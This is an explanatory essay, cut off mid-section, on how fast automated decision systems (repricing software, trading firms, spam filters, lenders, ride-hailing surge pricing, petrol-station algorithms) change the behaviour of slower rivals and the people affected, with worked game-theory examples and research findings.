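# How the speed of automated decisions changes other people's behaviour, and what that means for assessing AI systems

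## What does it mean for decision speed to change other people's behaviour?

Automated systems now set prices, trade shares, screen posts and score borrowers, usually faster than the people affected can respond. That speed can change what those people do. They may stop competing on price, act earlier than they would like, or behave better because they no longer gain from misconduct. These effects are easy to miss because they appear in the behaviour of people who do not run the system.

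Two online shops sell the same box of allergy tablets. One uses software that checks the other's price and responds to any change within minutes. The other can change its prices only on Sundays. In this invented example, a box costs the slow shop $6, and at $10 it sells 100 boxes a week, for a profit of $400. If it cuts the price to $9 and its rival stays at $10 all week, enough customers switch that it sells 160 boxes, and profit rises to $480. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, hardly anyone switches. Sales rise only to 110, because tablets are now slightly cheaper at both shops, and profit falls to $330. The cut would be profitable against another weekly shop, at least until the next Sunday, but the slow shop stops cutting its price because it loses money by doing so against the fast one.

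Real retailers differ in this way. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked hourly prices of allergy drugs at the five largest online retailers of those drugs. Two changed prices within an hour, one once a day, and two early every Sunday morning. The fastest firms reacted quickly to slower rivals' price changes. In a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown explained that slow rivals learn not to undercut such a firm and may "give up" on price competition, which can leave every shop's prices higher. The technology is cheap. They pointed to a repricing service that advertised reactions "in 90 seconds" for $249 a month, or hourly repricing for $79.

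### First-order and second-order effects

A first-order effect is what a system's decisions do while everyone else behaves as before. Here it benefits the fast shop's customers, who also get the lower price within minutes whenever the slow shop cuts a price. A second-order effect is what follows because other people change their behaviour in response to the system, or to what they expect of it. In this case, the slow shop after a while makes few cuts for the fast shop to match. An analyst who ran last year's prices through the software would find only the benefit, because the slow shop was still cutting prices then.

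A third party is anyone affected by a system who neither runs it nor chose to use it, such as the slow shop, a pedestrian near a driverless car, or a defendant whom a court scores for risk. Adaptation is the change a system causes in third parties' behaviour.

Other authors use "second-order" more loosely. *Second-order consequences* (Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp, 1969) applied the phrase to the impact of technology. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the immediate outputs of an AI system first-order, and counts "any long-term outcomes and consequences" of its use as second-order. Under the narrower definition, an effect is second-order only if it involves people adapting their behaviour, however long that takes. If a lender's software slowly fills a credit register with wrong entries that harm borrowers years later, the harm is long-term but not second-order,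 because nobody has adapted. A trader who withdraws an offer within a millisecond, for fear of a faster trader, has adapted, so that effect is second-order despite being almost immediate.

A more closely related idea is the "Ripple Effect Trap" (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which is the failure to consider how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, the paper that describes the trap, also shows why people's reactions matter to anyone who certifies a system. A vendor may guarantee that a court's risk tool, at given thresholds, keeps racial disparities below some level. But the guarantee may not hold in practice, because judges follow the tool's recommendations only some of the time.

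### What "speed" covers

"Speed" can refer to several quantities, and a system can be fast in one sense and slow in another. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the system's response to it. Update frequency is how often a party can change its action or its decision rule. Throughput is the number of decisions a system makes in a given time. A spam filter may sort each message in milliseconds although its owner retrains it only once a month, so it has a short reaction time but a low update frequency. A bank that clears ten million payments in one overnight batch has high throughput, but a customer who pays at nine in the morning still waits until the next day. Which quantity matters depends on the person affected. A spammer who wants to know how long a new trick will work needs to know how often the filter is retrained, whereas the bank's customer has reason to care only about the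 wait.

*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) starts instead from the person being judged and distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed. Duration is how long a judgment takes. A filter that instantly judges a post threatening to kill someone cannot take into account later posts, which reveal that the threat was aimed at a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. Timing is when the system intervenes. Lawmakers have proposed built-in breathalysers that would stop a drunk driver's car from starting, whereas police punish drunk driving after it happens. Frequency is how often judgments recur. Credit scores once changed roughly monthly and now change constantly. Lived time is how all this feels to the people concerned. Many find it creepy when an advertisement appears moments after a conversation on the same subject, even though there is little evidence that their phones are listening.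 Susser admits to speculating about this last dimension.

The four are connected, because a judgment that takes less time can be made more often. Susser does not hold that speed is bad in general, since the US Constitution promises defendants a speedy trial, while many people expect legislatures to be slow. Much of his concern is with first-order effects. For example, a filter that misreads a joke has made a mistake, whatever anyone does next. A second-order effect begins when users see this happen and stop making jokes.

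### Why relative speed matters

A system's speed relative to other people matters more here than its absolute speed. A retailer that reprices hourly has 168 opportunities to respond to each price change by a rival that reprices weekly, but it would be far too slow for a stock exchange. A party's speed advantage is the gap between how fast it can respond and how fast others can.

Share trading offers unusually direct measurements of decision speed and its effects. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The study timed how quickly each firm could initiate a trade after someone else accepted one of its standing offers. Firms' speed rankings, rather than their absolute delays, explained the differences in their trading performance. When the Stockholm exchange offered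 faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that became relatively faster did better than those that became relatively slower. The fastest firms cut their delays substantially over the five years, yet revenue stayed concentrated among a few firms.

When one firm upgrades, every other firm therefore becomes relatively slower, even though it has changed nothing. These revenue figures suggest that the slower firms have a strong motive to adapt, because a firm that falls in the speed ranking must either respond or expect to earn less. The figures don't by themselves show that firms do adapt, since they measure revenue rather than behaviour.

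When a system deals with people rather than other machines, extra speed soon stops giving it any meaningful further advantage. Someone who needs ten minutes to read a notice and write an objection is no worse off when the system acts in a millisecond than when it acts in a second.

### How speed reaches behaviour

The speed of a decision can affect other people's behaviour by changing their incentives or expectations, or by taking away the time in which they would have responded.

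A fast reaction can change people's incentives by changing what an action is worth to them. In the tablet example, it makes a price cut that would have earned an extra $80 lose $70 instead. The same effect can be beneficial, as when a supplier tempted to cheat stays honest because their partner can detect the cheating and stop payment at once.

Expecting a rival to be fast can change people's behaviour even when the expectation is false. The slow shop might stop cutting prices because its owner has heard that the rival bought a repricing subscription, even if the rival never switched it on. Fear of falling behind can also rest on expectations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that the US might turn to autonomous weapons if adversaries adopted them first and put it at a disadvantage by "operating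 at machine speed". Work was describing a response to an adversary's actual advantage, but a planner who waits for proof of one may act too late, so in practice a forecast of the adversary's speed could be enough to prompt the same response.

Speed can also change behaviour by leaving people less time to respond. A person may have the same incentives as before and know exactly what the system will do, but have no time to check, bargain or object. They can then only act earlier, prepare in advance or do nothing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. Historians still dispute how much it mattered, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. The railways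 could do harm while working just as their builders intended, a possibility that talk of accidents and misuse leaves out.

### Best response, leader, follower and commitment

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, a party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. If a colleague always takes the 8:15 train and you want to avoid her, your best response is to take any other train.

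In a game played in sequence, the leader acts first, anticipating the follower's reaction, and the follower responds to what the leader did. The faster party is often the follower. For example, a shop that fixes its price on Sunday is the leader if its competitor can change prices all week, because it must anticipate those changes. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes a spam filter whose owner retrains it every couple of hours, while spammers revise their messages once a week. It is pointless for the spammers to write the message that best evades the current filter, because that filter will be replaced within hours. They do better to choose a message that will get through once the filter has adjusted to it.

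Commitment means being bound to an action or rule in a way that others can see and rely on. A price-match promise in a shop window is a commitment to a rule. Software can also commit a firm to a rule. A manager might overlook a rival's price cut or let it pass, but a program set to match every cut will match it. Brown and MacKay therefore treat frequency and commitment as separate features of pricing technology. Slow pricing also creates commitment, because a shop that sets prices weekly cannot change Sunday's price on Monday. Economists had long doubted models in which one firm holds to a price while another reacts, because the first firm would usually want to revise its price. Brown and MacKay argue that differences in pricing technology make such commitments credible.

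### Telling speed apart from scale, error and opacity

Fast automated systems are often also large, mistaken and hard to understand, and writers tend to list these properties together. For example, Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. To tell whether speed causes a particular response, it helps to ask whether the response would disappear if the same decisions came slowly.

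The slow shop's behaviour depends on the fast shop's speed, because undercutting would be profitable again if the fast shop could change its prices only once a week. In other cases, people would behave the same way even if decisions were slower. Loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their scores, an example from Zrnic and colleagues, are responding to the scoring rule and would open the cards even if the bank took a month to reply. A job-seeker who gives up because every employer in town uses the same screening software is responding to scale, and would give up even if each rejection took three weeks. Users who avoid a harmless word because a filter wrongly deletes it are responding to error, and someone who does not appeal because the decision came without reasons is responding to opacity.

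The test must compare the same decisions at different speeds. Slowing a moderation system may also give it more context and make its rulings more accurate, so if users then relax, either the delay or the accuracy could be the cause. The test must also be applied separately to each sense of speed. An agency could take a week over every case and still, with enough computers, decide a million cases a week, so the longer wait would not remove a response to the volume of decisions. In practice, slowing decisions will often shrink a response without eliminating it, in which case speed is only part of the cause.

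### Wiener's worry about fast machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised an early version of the worry about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but argued that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no longer of any use. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. In another example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

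Arthur Samuel, who wrote a pioneering checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, only the intentions its programmer specified and those that follow from them. This answers the fear that machines will have purposes of their own, but it is a weaker response to the example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions.

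Both men were discussing the relation between people and their own machine. The danger Wiener described arises when man and machine work together on "two distinct time scales", and the person harmed in his bottle factory example is the one who programmed the factory. The harm is first-order because it occurs even if customers and competing factories don't change their behaviour. Wiener twice came close to discussing how speed changes other people's behaviour. He observed that human opponents can beat a rigid checkers program with tricks that may fail once the program learns. This is adaptation, but not to speed. He also said that similar difficulties arise whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

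Current writing on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, mostly continues Wiener's argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies the problem as agents whose speed and volume exceed what the legally responsible human can supervise, especially where people must answer for many agents at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency shutdown and rollback may not work, particularly when an agent's actions are irreversible. Better oversight would ease those problems but would not help the slow shop, because its rival already has full control of the pricing software, which is matching prices as the rival intended.

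## How does reacting faster change who adapts to whom?

A bank that lends on the basis of credit scores gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, whether or not doing so makes them more likely to repay. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, such as "lend" and "refuse", and the problem is strategic when people who know the rule change the information it uses. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) distinguishes gaming from improvement. An applicant who opens credit cards she doesn't need is gaming, because she changes only what the bank observes, whereas paying off a debt also improves her actual finances. In both cases the bank chose its rule using records of people who had not yet adapted to it.

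### The usual order of play

Most work on the problem treats the decision-maker as the leader, so the bank picks the rule that will serve it best once applicants have adapted. Economists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game and its outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) uses this setup, in which people know the chosen rule and adjust their features to it at some cost.

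Zrnic and colleagues pointed out that this order assumes people respond instantly, so that the bank only ever sees applicants who have finished adjusting to its current rule. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that revises its formula once a year, but it is a poor fit for a platform that retrains its classifier several times a day on the behaviour of people who take weeks to change their habits.

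### Planning for the reaction

Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it updates its rule less often than people update their behaviour, and reactive if it updates more often. The labels refer only to update frequency, so a proactive spam filter need not be more sophisticated than a reactive one.

Spammers choose a kind of message, μ, and face a filter, θ. Their loss, R(μ, θ), falls as more people click. If the filter stays in place for months, they should choose the μ that minimises R(μ, θ), which is the best response to the current filter. If the owner instead retrains the filter every two hours and spammers change their messages weekly, the filter they studied is in force for about 1% of the week. Their loss is then close to R(μ, θ_R(μ)), where θ_R(μ) is the filter that results from retraining on μ.

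How quickly a spam filter adjusts can change which message spammers should send, as some invented numbers show. A lurid message gets 1,000 clicks an hour until the filter learns to catch it, and 10 an hour afterwards. A dull message that resembles ordinary business mail gets 50 an hour all week, because the filter can't block it without blocking real mail. If the filter doesn't change all week, the lurid message gets 168,000 clicks and the dull one gets 8,400. If the filter adjusts after two hours, the lurid message gets only 3,660, so the spammers should send the dull one.

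### A game in which both sides prefer the fast platform

In the spam example, the filter's speed makes the spammers worse off, but a fast system can also help the people who adapt to it. Suppose a landlord advertises flats on a lettings site. The landlord can describe them honestly or inflate the descriptions, and the site can be lenient, publishing whatever it receives, or strict, inspecting each flat first. The landlord's payoff comes first in each cell.

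| | Site is lenient | Site is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Landlord inflates | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the site sets its policy once a year and the landlord can rewrite the listings at any time, the site leads. Under a lenient policy, the landlord would inflate the listings to get 4 instead of 3, and the site would get 0. Under a strict policy, the landlord would be honest to get 1 instead of 0, and the site would get 2. The site therefore chooses the strict policy.

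Suppose that the landlord rewrites the listings once a year and the site can change its policy the same day, so the landlord leads. If the landlord inflates, the site becomes strict because it then gets 1 instead of 0, and the landlord gets nothing. If the landlord is honest, the site relaxes because it then gets 3 instead of 2, and the landlord also gets 3. The landlord therefore chooses honesty.

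The landlord gains from the site's speed because it removes the temptation to inflate listings. The landlord can get the payoff of 4 only while the site remains lenient towards inflated listings. A slow site protects itself by inspecting everyone, because the landlord would otherwise take that payoff, but a fast site doesn't need to inspect everyone.

### What Zrnic and colleagues proved

The general result is that the slower party ends up as the leader. Each epoch consists of one update by the slower party followed by many by the faster one. With enough updates, the faster party comes close to its best response before the slower one moves again. The slower party's result in each epoch therefore depends on its own action and the faster party's near-best response to it. If the slower party learns from experience, its average results approach those of a leader who had foreseen that response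 from the start. A proactive decision-maker, which updates more slowly than the people it makes decisions about, thus reaches the equilibrium in which it leads. A reactive one updates faster than they do and reaches the equilibrium in which the people lead.

A proactive decision-maker has more work to do than a reactive one, which only has to keep retraining on the latest data. The proactive one doesn't know what people value, so it has to experiment. In each epoch of the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, it nudges its rule in a random direction, waits for people to adjust, then uses its measured loss to choose the next rule. Under their conditions, the guaranteed limit on its average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many epochs.

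They then asked which order each side would prefer, using two standard prediction methods. Linear regression, which predicts a number by weighting a person's features, shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 1, and everyone can exaggerate it by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. If people exaggerate by m, a model retrained on their data gives the feature a weight of 1/(1 + m²), and each person gains m/(1 + m²). The gain is 0.5 when m is 1 but only 0.4 when m is 2, because the model discounts the feature more heavily. People who lead therefore stop at 1. If the decision-maker leads, the weight is fixed before people choose, so each extra unit of exaggeration raises their prediction and they go to 2. The decision-maker expects this and sets the weight at 1/5. Both sides do worse than when people lead, with people gaining 0.4 instead of 0.5 and the decision-maker's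 avoidable loss being 0.4 instead of 0.25.

This example depends on a simplified regression with no constant term. A constant term could have subtracted an exaggeration common to everyone, leaving nobody with a gain.

Zrnic and colleagues found a similar result for logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, when only people whose true answer is "no", such as borrowers who would default, can exaggerate their features. They proved that neither these people nor the decision-maker does worse when these people lead, and that in some cases both do strictly better. In simulations with an exaggeration limit of 2, both sides did better with the people leading when the true answer was "yes" in a tenth or half of the cases. When it was "yes" in nine tenths, or when the limit was 1, the order made no difference to the outcome. Borrowers who would repay enter this comparison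 only through the lender's accuracy, so "both sides" means the lender and the people trying to mislead it.

### Drivers who log off to raise the price

The ride-hailing example in Zrnic and colleagues comes from *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017), which uses interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regain autonomy from the software that manages them. Uber's surge pricing raises fares when drivers are scarce. Some drivers acted first to trigger this increase. They arranged to log off together, waited for the fare to rise and then came back. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote, in a post quoted in the University of Warwick's 2017 account of the research.

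Whether drivers gain by logging off to raise fares depends on how many join in. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, modelled two drivers competing for between one and two customers on average. For illustration, suppose the average is 1.5, with a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge of another $10. If both drivers stay online, each expects $7.50. If both log off and return, the fare doubles and each expects $15. If only one logs off, the fare rises to $13.33, but the driver who stayed takes the first customer and the other expects just $6.67. Each driver should therefore log off only if confident that the other will. With more customers, a driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does. With few customers and a small surge, each driver does better by staying online, even though both would earn more if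 they both logged off.

Schröder and colleagues also looked for signs of the practice in Uber's prices on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, where earlier reports had described switch-offs, evening fares jumped repeatedly without a matching change in the passenger capacity of arriving flights. Several other places, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, had similar patterns. These patterns suggest switch-offs, but the researchers could not see which drivers were online and do not conclude that drivers caused every surge.

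This case only partly fits the idea of a fast decision-maker. In the Schröder model, drivers profit because they can accept a customer before the price adjusts to their return. If the software lowered the fare the instant they logged back on, logging off would earn them nothing. The platform reacts quickly enough for drivers to trigger a surge within an evening, but too slowly to end the surge before they profit from it. A faster platform could therefore prevent this form of manipulation.

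### When the assumptions fail

The theorem requires a large gap between the two speeds. If the landlord and the site adjust at about the same pace, neither can rely on the other's reaction, and their choices may cycle. The landlord inflates because the site is lenient, the site becomes strict, the landlord turns honest, and the site relaxes again. Without a leader, the game's only equilibrium is for each side to choose at random with equal odds, which gives them average payoffs of 2 and 1.5. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found similar cycles in a model of lenders and loan applicants who adapt at equal rates. When most lenders were moderate, weak applicants faked more, so lenders became stricter and the applicants went back to improving their finances. These cycles appeared only when strict lenders told rejected applicants how to qualify,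 and only from some starting points.

Both sides may be able to choose how fast they react. Zrnic and colleagues hold the people's pace fixed, but note that if both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each might try to be slower than the other, possibly until they stopped interacting. A decision-maker can also keep the lead by leaving its most recent observations out when it updates its rules, as in *Learning to Lead* (2025). What people do today then affects the rules only much later. If they care less about the distant future than the present, they have little reason to try to manipulate the updates, so they act roughly as if only the current round mattered.

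People must also learn to expect the reaction. Suppose the landlord always responds to the policy in force on the day of the yearly rewrite. If the site is lenient that day, the landlord inflates, and the site becomes strict for the rest of the year. The next year the landlord sees a strict site and is honest, so the site relaxes. The landlord's payoff alternates between 0 and 3, and the site's between 1 and 3. The landlord therefore averages 1.5, half of what it would get by anticipating the reaction, and the fast site averages 2, no better than a slow one.

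Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't. Nearly half said they adapted to algorithms this way in daily life, so many people may not. However, the experimenters had explained the algorithm to participants, whereas the theorem requires people to work out the algorithm's reaction from experience.

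In the Couto model, applicants don't look ahead. Strategies that currently do well spread within each group, and lenders who adapt faster can end up worse off. Moderate lenders accept weak applicants who fake their applications, while strict lenders catch them but also reject sound applicants who haven't paid to strengthen theirs. When lenders adapted five times as fast as applicants instead of at the same rate, the share of starting points that led to moderate lending, with all weak applicants faking, rose from 30% to 52%. With the payoffs used in that comparison, lenders earn an average of 9.5 per applicant in this outcome, against 17 in the outcome with strict lending.

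Couto and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully agree with the earlier theorem, and suggest that having many lenders instead of one may explain the difference. The applicants' lack of foresight seems at least as important. Leading requires choosing an action for the response it will bring, but the applicants only copy whatever works against the current lenders. In that version of the model, faking is also easier than improving and gets the same answer from either kind of lender, so it spreads however fast the lenders adapt.

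People can't plan much around a reaction they can't predict, but the reaction doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. In the lettings game, if the site responds correctly with probability q, honesty earns the landlord 1 + 2q on average and inflating the listing earns 4 − 4q, so honesty pays as long as the site is right more than half the time. This requires the landlord to know that the response depends on the listing. A landlord who sees no connection will inflate it whenever they think the site will probably be lenient.

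*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, from before and after Uber made fares and pay depend on a wider set of factors, some of them undisclosed. Pay and the allocation of jobs became less predictable. This suggests that drivers would find it harder to anticipate the software's response, and so harder to lead, however quickly it responds. The study doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since Uber changed how it calculated pay and its own share at the same time.

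Zrnic and colleagues also assume that people act as one player, who chooses a single summary of everyone's behaviour, μ. But one applicant among a million can't get a bank to trust a feature again by not exaggerating it. The restraint that helped everyone in the regression example needs either the kind of coordination that Uber drivers sought on their forum or a system that responds to each person separately.

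Research has only partly addressed these questions. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), a paper on predictions that change what they predict, summarises Zrnic and colleagues as showing that how fast each side adapts relative to the other can reverse which side adapts to the other. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), however, the decision-maker still reveals a rule in each round before the next person responds. Huang and colleagues add several stages of classification, each with a higher bar and a larger reward. This changes what people adapt to, but they don't examine who adapts faster.

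### Who gains from the reversal

Whether people benefit from leading depends on the game. The landlord and the site both gain, while the spammers lose the easy profits they could make against a fixed filter. In the Couto model, fast lenders more often reach an outcome that is worse for them but better for applicants, because sound borrowers get loans without having to polish their applications and weak ones get loans by faking.

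Counting third parties can change the balance again. Uber passengers take no part in the game between drivers and software, but they pay the higher fare when a switch-off succeeds. The lettings table leaves out tenants. Suppose that even honest landlords overlook dangerous boilers, that inspections find them, and that leniency therefore reduces tenants' payoff by 4 on average. When the site is slow and strict, the three parties' payoffs are 1, 2 and 0, a total of 3. When it is fast and lenient, they are 3, 3 and −4, a total of only 2, but the landlord and the site would both still choose the fast system.

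## Why can a fast pricing algorithm lead slower rivals to raise prices?

In the lettings game, the landlord and the site both gain when the site is fast. Two competing shops can also both gain from a difference in speed, but at their customers' expense. The slow shop charges more because undercutting is no longer profitable, and the fast shop can then charge more too. The shops don't need to agree to this or even communicate.

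### What online retailers' prices show

Brown and MacKay collected 3.6 million hourly prices from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They did not disclose which retailer was which. To see whether the two fastest retailers responded to slower ones, they compared weeks in which a slower retailer that repriced on Sundays changed a product's price with weeks in which it didn't. After a change, the fastest retailer made 0.8 more price changes than usual to the same product over the next three days, compared with an average of 5.7. The second-fastest made 0.3 more, compared with an average of 0.9. Neither became more active before the Sunday change, which makes it less likely that all the retailers were reacting to the same shift in costs or demand.

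The response took about two to three days, although both retailers could change prices within an hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that the delay may be due to the time it takes to collect and process rivals' prices. Update frequency therefore overstates how quickly these firms reacted.

Slower retailers also charged more. For the same product at the same time, the retailer that repriced daily charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the two weekly repricers charged about 30% more. Shipping costs do not seem to explain the gap. Differences in customers could still explain part of it, since a retailer whose customers rarely compare prices can charge more however often it changes prices.

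### Why a low price gains the slow shop little

A small example shows why a slow shop might charge more. Two shops have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + 0.5r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop's best response to its rival's price is 0.5 + 0.25r. If both set prices at the same time and neither can react, they each charge 0.667 and earn 0.444.

Now suppose one shop can react at once. It will charge 0.5 plus a quarter of the slow shop's price, so the slow shop's demand becomes q = 1.25 − 0.875p. A price cut of 0.1 now wins the slow shop only 0.0875 in extra sales instead of 0.1, because the fast shop's price falls as well. The slow shop's most profitable price is therefore 0.714, and the fast shop responds with 0.679. Profits rise to 0.446 for the slow shop and 0.460 for the fast one. Buyers pay about 4% more per item on average and buy about 2% less.

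As with the allergy tablets, a small price cut would still be profitable if the fast shop didn't respond, so the slow shop raises its price less when that response is delayed. If the slow shop reprices weekly and the fast one takes three days to respond, the slow shop gets three days of extra sales from a cut. In the example, it then charges 0.693, a little over halfway from the simultaneous price to the price it would charge against an instant response.

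The best-known estimate of the cost to consumers comes from Brown and MacKay, who fitted a model to the five retailers' relative prices and to market shares inferred mainly from Google searches. They estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5.2% and reduced consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4.1%. The estimate may be too high, because the model assumes that faster firms respond before slower ones have made many sales, and the delays in the data were two to three days.

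The slow shop may have little reason to catch up. If both shops could reprice equally often and neither was committed to a rule, they would return to charging 0.667, and the slow shop's profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444. It therefore gains from staying slow, though its rival gains more. But equal speed does not guarantee competitive prices if each shop commits to a program that responds to the other's price. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can support prices as high as two colluding firms would choose.

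### What commitment adds

So far in the example, the fast shop always does whatever is most profitable at that moment. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines what happens if the shop also commits to a program that it can't revise at will.

The model has two parameters, speed and commitment. Speed, α, is the share of the slow firm's pricing period that remains after the fast firm responds. If the slow firm reprices hourly and the fast one responds after 15 minutes, α is 3/4. Commitment is βγ, where γ is the probability that the fast firm must keep its program for another period and β is the weight it gives to the next period's profit. A patient firm that rarely rewrites its program has a βγ close to 1.

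The fast firm chooses a target price for itself and another for the slow firm. Its program charges the first price as long as the slow firm charges the second. If the slow firm charges anything else, the program switches to the fast firm's ordinary best response. Brown and MacKay call the outcome a "coercive equilibrium", a technical term that leaves open whether anyone is coerced in a moral sense.

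In the two-shop example, with an instant reaction and full commitment, the fast shop does best with target prices of 0.965 for itself and 1.062 for the slow shop. If the slow shop complies, it earns 0.446 and the fast shop's profit rises to 0.546. The slow shop gains nothing by refusing, because the most it could then earn is also 0.446, by charging 0.714 as before.

The fast shop's speed makes its threat effective, because the slow shop has no time to profit from a lower price. But the slow shop must also believe it will be rewarded for charging a high price, which requires the fast shop to commit to its program. Once the slow shop has set its price at 1.062, the fast shop would earn more by undercutting it at 0.766, which would raise the fast shop's profit to 0.586 and cut the slow shop's to 0.340. A slow shop that expected this would not charge 1.062, so the fast shop can get the high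 price only if its program prevents it from dropping to 0.766.

The table compares these outcomes with collusion, in which the two shops choose prices together to maximise their joint profit.

| | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's profit | Slow shop's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Fast shop reacts at once | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.850 |
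| Fast shop reacts at once and is fully committed | 0.965 | 1.062 | 0.546 | 0.446 | 0.490 |
| Collusion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Consumers do slightly worse under full coercion than under collusion. Colluding shops wouldn't raise one price above 1, because the lost sales would reduce their joint profit. The fast shop gains some of the customers its rival loses, so it pushes the slow shop's price past the collusive level and keeps its own slightly below.

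This happens only when speed and commitment are both close to their maximum. In Brown and MacKay's example, which uses a different demand curve, the slow firm's price rises above the collusive level when commitment is full and α exceeds about 0.8. With both at their maximum, the two prices are 93% and 115% above the simultaneous level. With only one advantage, they are at most 14% above it. Competition also weakens the effect, but slowly. A fast firm facing ten slow rivals can still hold prices 18% above the competitive level. If the program instantly matches any other price instead of switching to its best response, two similar firms end up at exactly the collusive price.

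### Why the slow firm need not understand what is happening

In standard models of collusion, a firm avoids cutting its price because its rivals would retaliate and reduce its future profits. A firm that cares only about this week's profit will cut anyway, so collusion breaks down. A fast rival can still lead such a firm to raise its price, because the rival can retaliate within the same week.

A slow firm doesn't need to know that it has a fast rival to end up raising its prices. Brown and MacKay consider a naive firm that uses gradient learning, which means trying different prices and moving in whichever direction increases profit. If two such firms set prices simultaneously, they end up charging competitive prices. A naive firm ends up charging more than that when its rival is a fast firm with a suitable program.

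Suppose the fast shop in the example always charges 10% less than the slow one. The slow shop can then earn more by raising its price, even though the undercutting looks like vigorous competition. It earns 0.422 at a price of 0.667 and 0.448 at 0.8, so it keeps raising its price until it reaches 0.909, where it earns 0.455. Because the fast shop raises its price too, the slow shop loses few customers. From the slow shop's own accounts, it looks as if customers don't much mind higher prices. The fast shop ends up charging 0.818 and earning 0.521.

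In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, with α at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, which would be less than five months for a firm that reprices weekly. The simulations assume that the fast firm knows enough about demand to choose a good rule and then sticks to it. They show that the strategy could work, but they don't show that any retailer uses it.

### German petrol stations: prices rose when both rivals adopted

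Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on competition. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing patterns. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widespread.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, if a station bought it because local competition had become tougher, the software would look less profitable than it is. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters as an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should not depend on conditions at a particular station.

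In a 2020 working paper from the same project, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. This suggests the software did more than help stations predict demand, since a station with no competitors could also have profited from better predictions. Where there were exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

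That result is evidence against the simplest version of the speed explanation, in which one fast firm is enough to raise both firms' prices. It is not decisive, because the software may not have made a station much faster than its neighbour. But the large increase came when both stations had the software, so something other than one firm's speed advantage was probably responsible.

Both stations may have become committed to programs that respond quickly. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) model two sellers who occasionally revise such programs. In the simplest case, each can charge only a competitive price or a monopoly price. If one seller always charges the competitive price, the other can choose a program that matches it without losing any profit for now. When the first seller next revises its program, its best choice is to start at the monopoly price and match from then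 on, because it knows the other will follow. For standard profit functions, both sellers always end up at the monopoly price. With more possible prices, both still earn more than they would under competition.

### What happened when Coles lost its fast data

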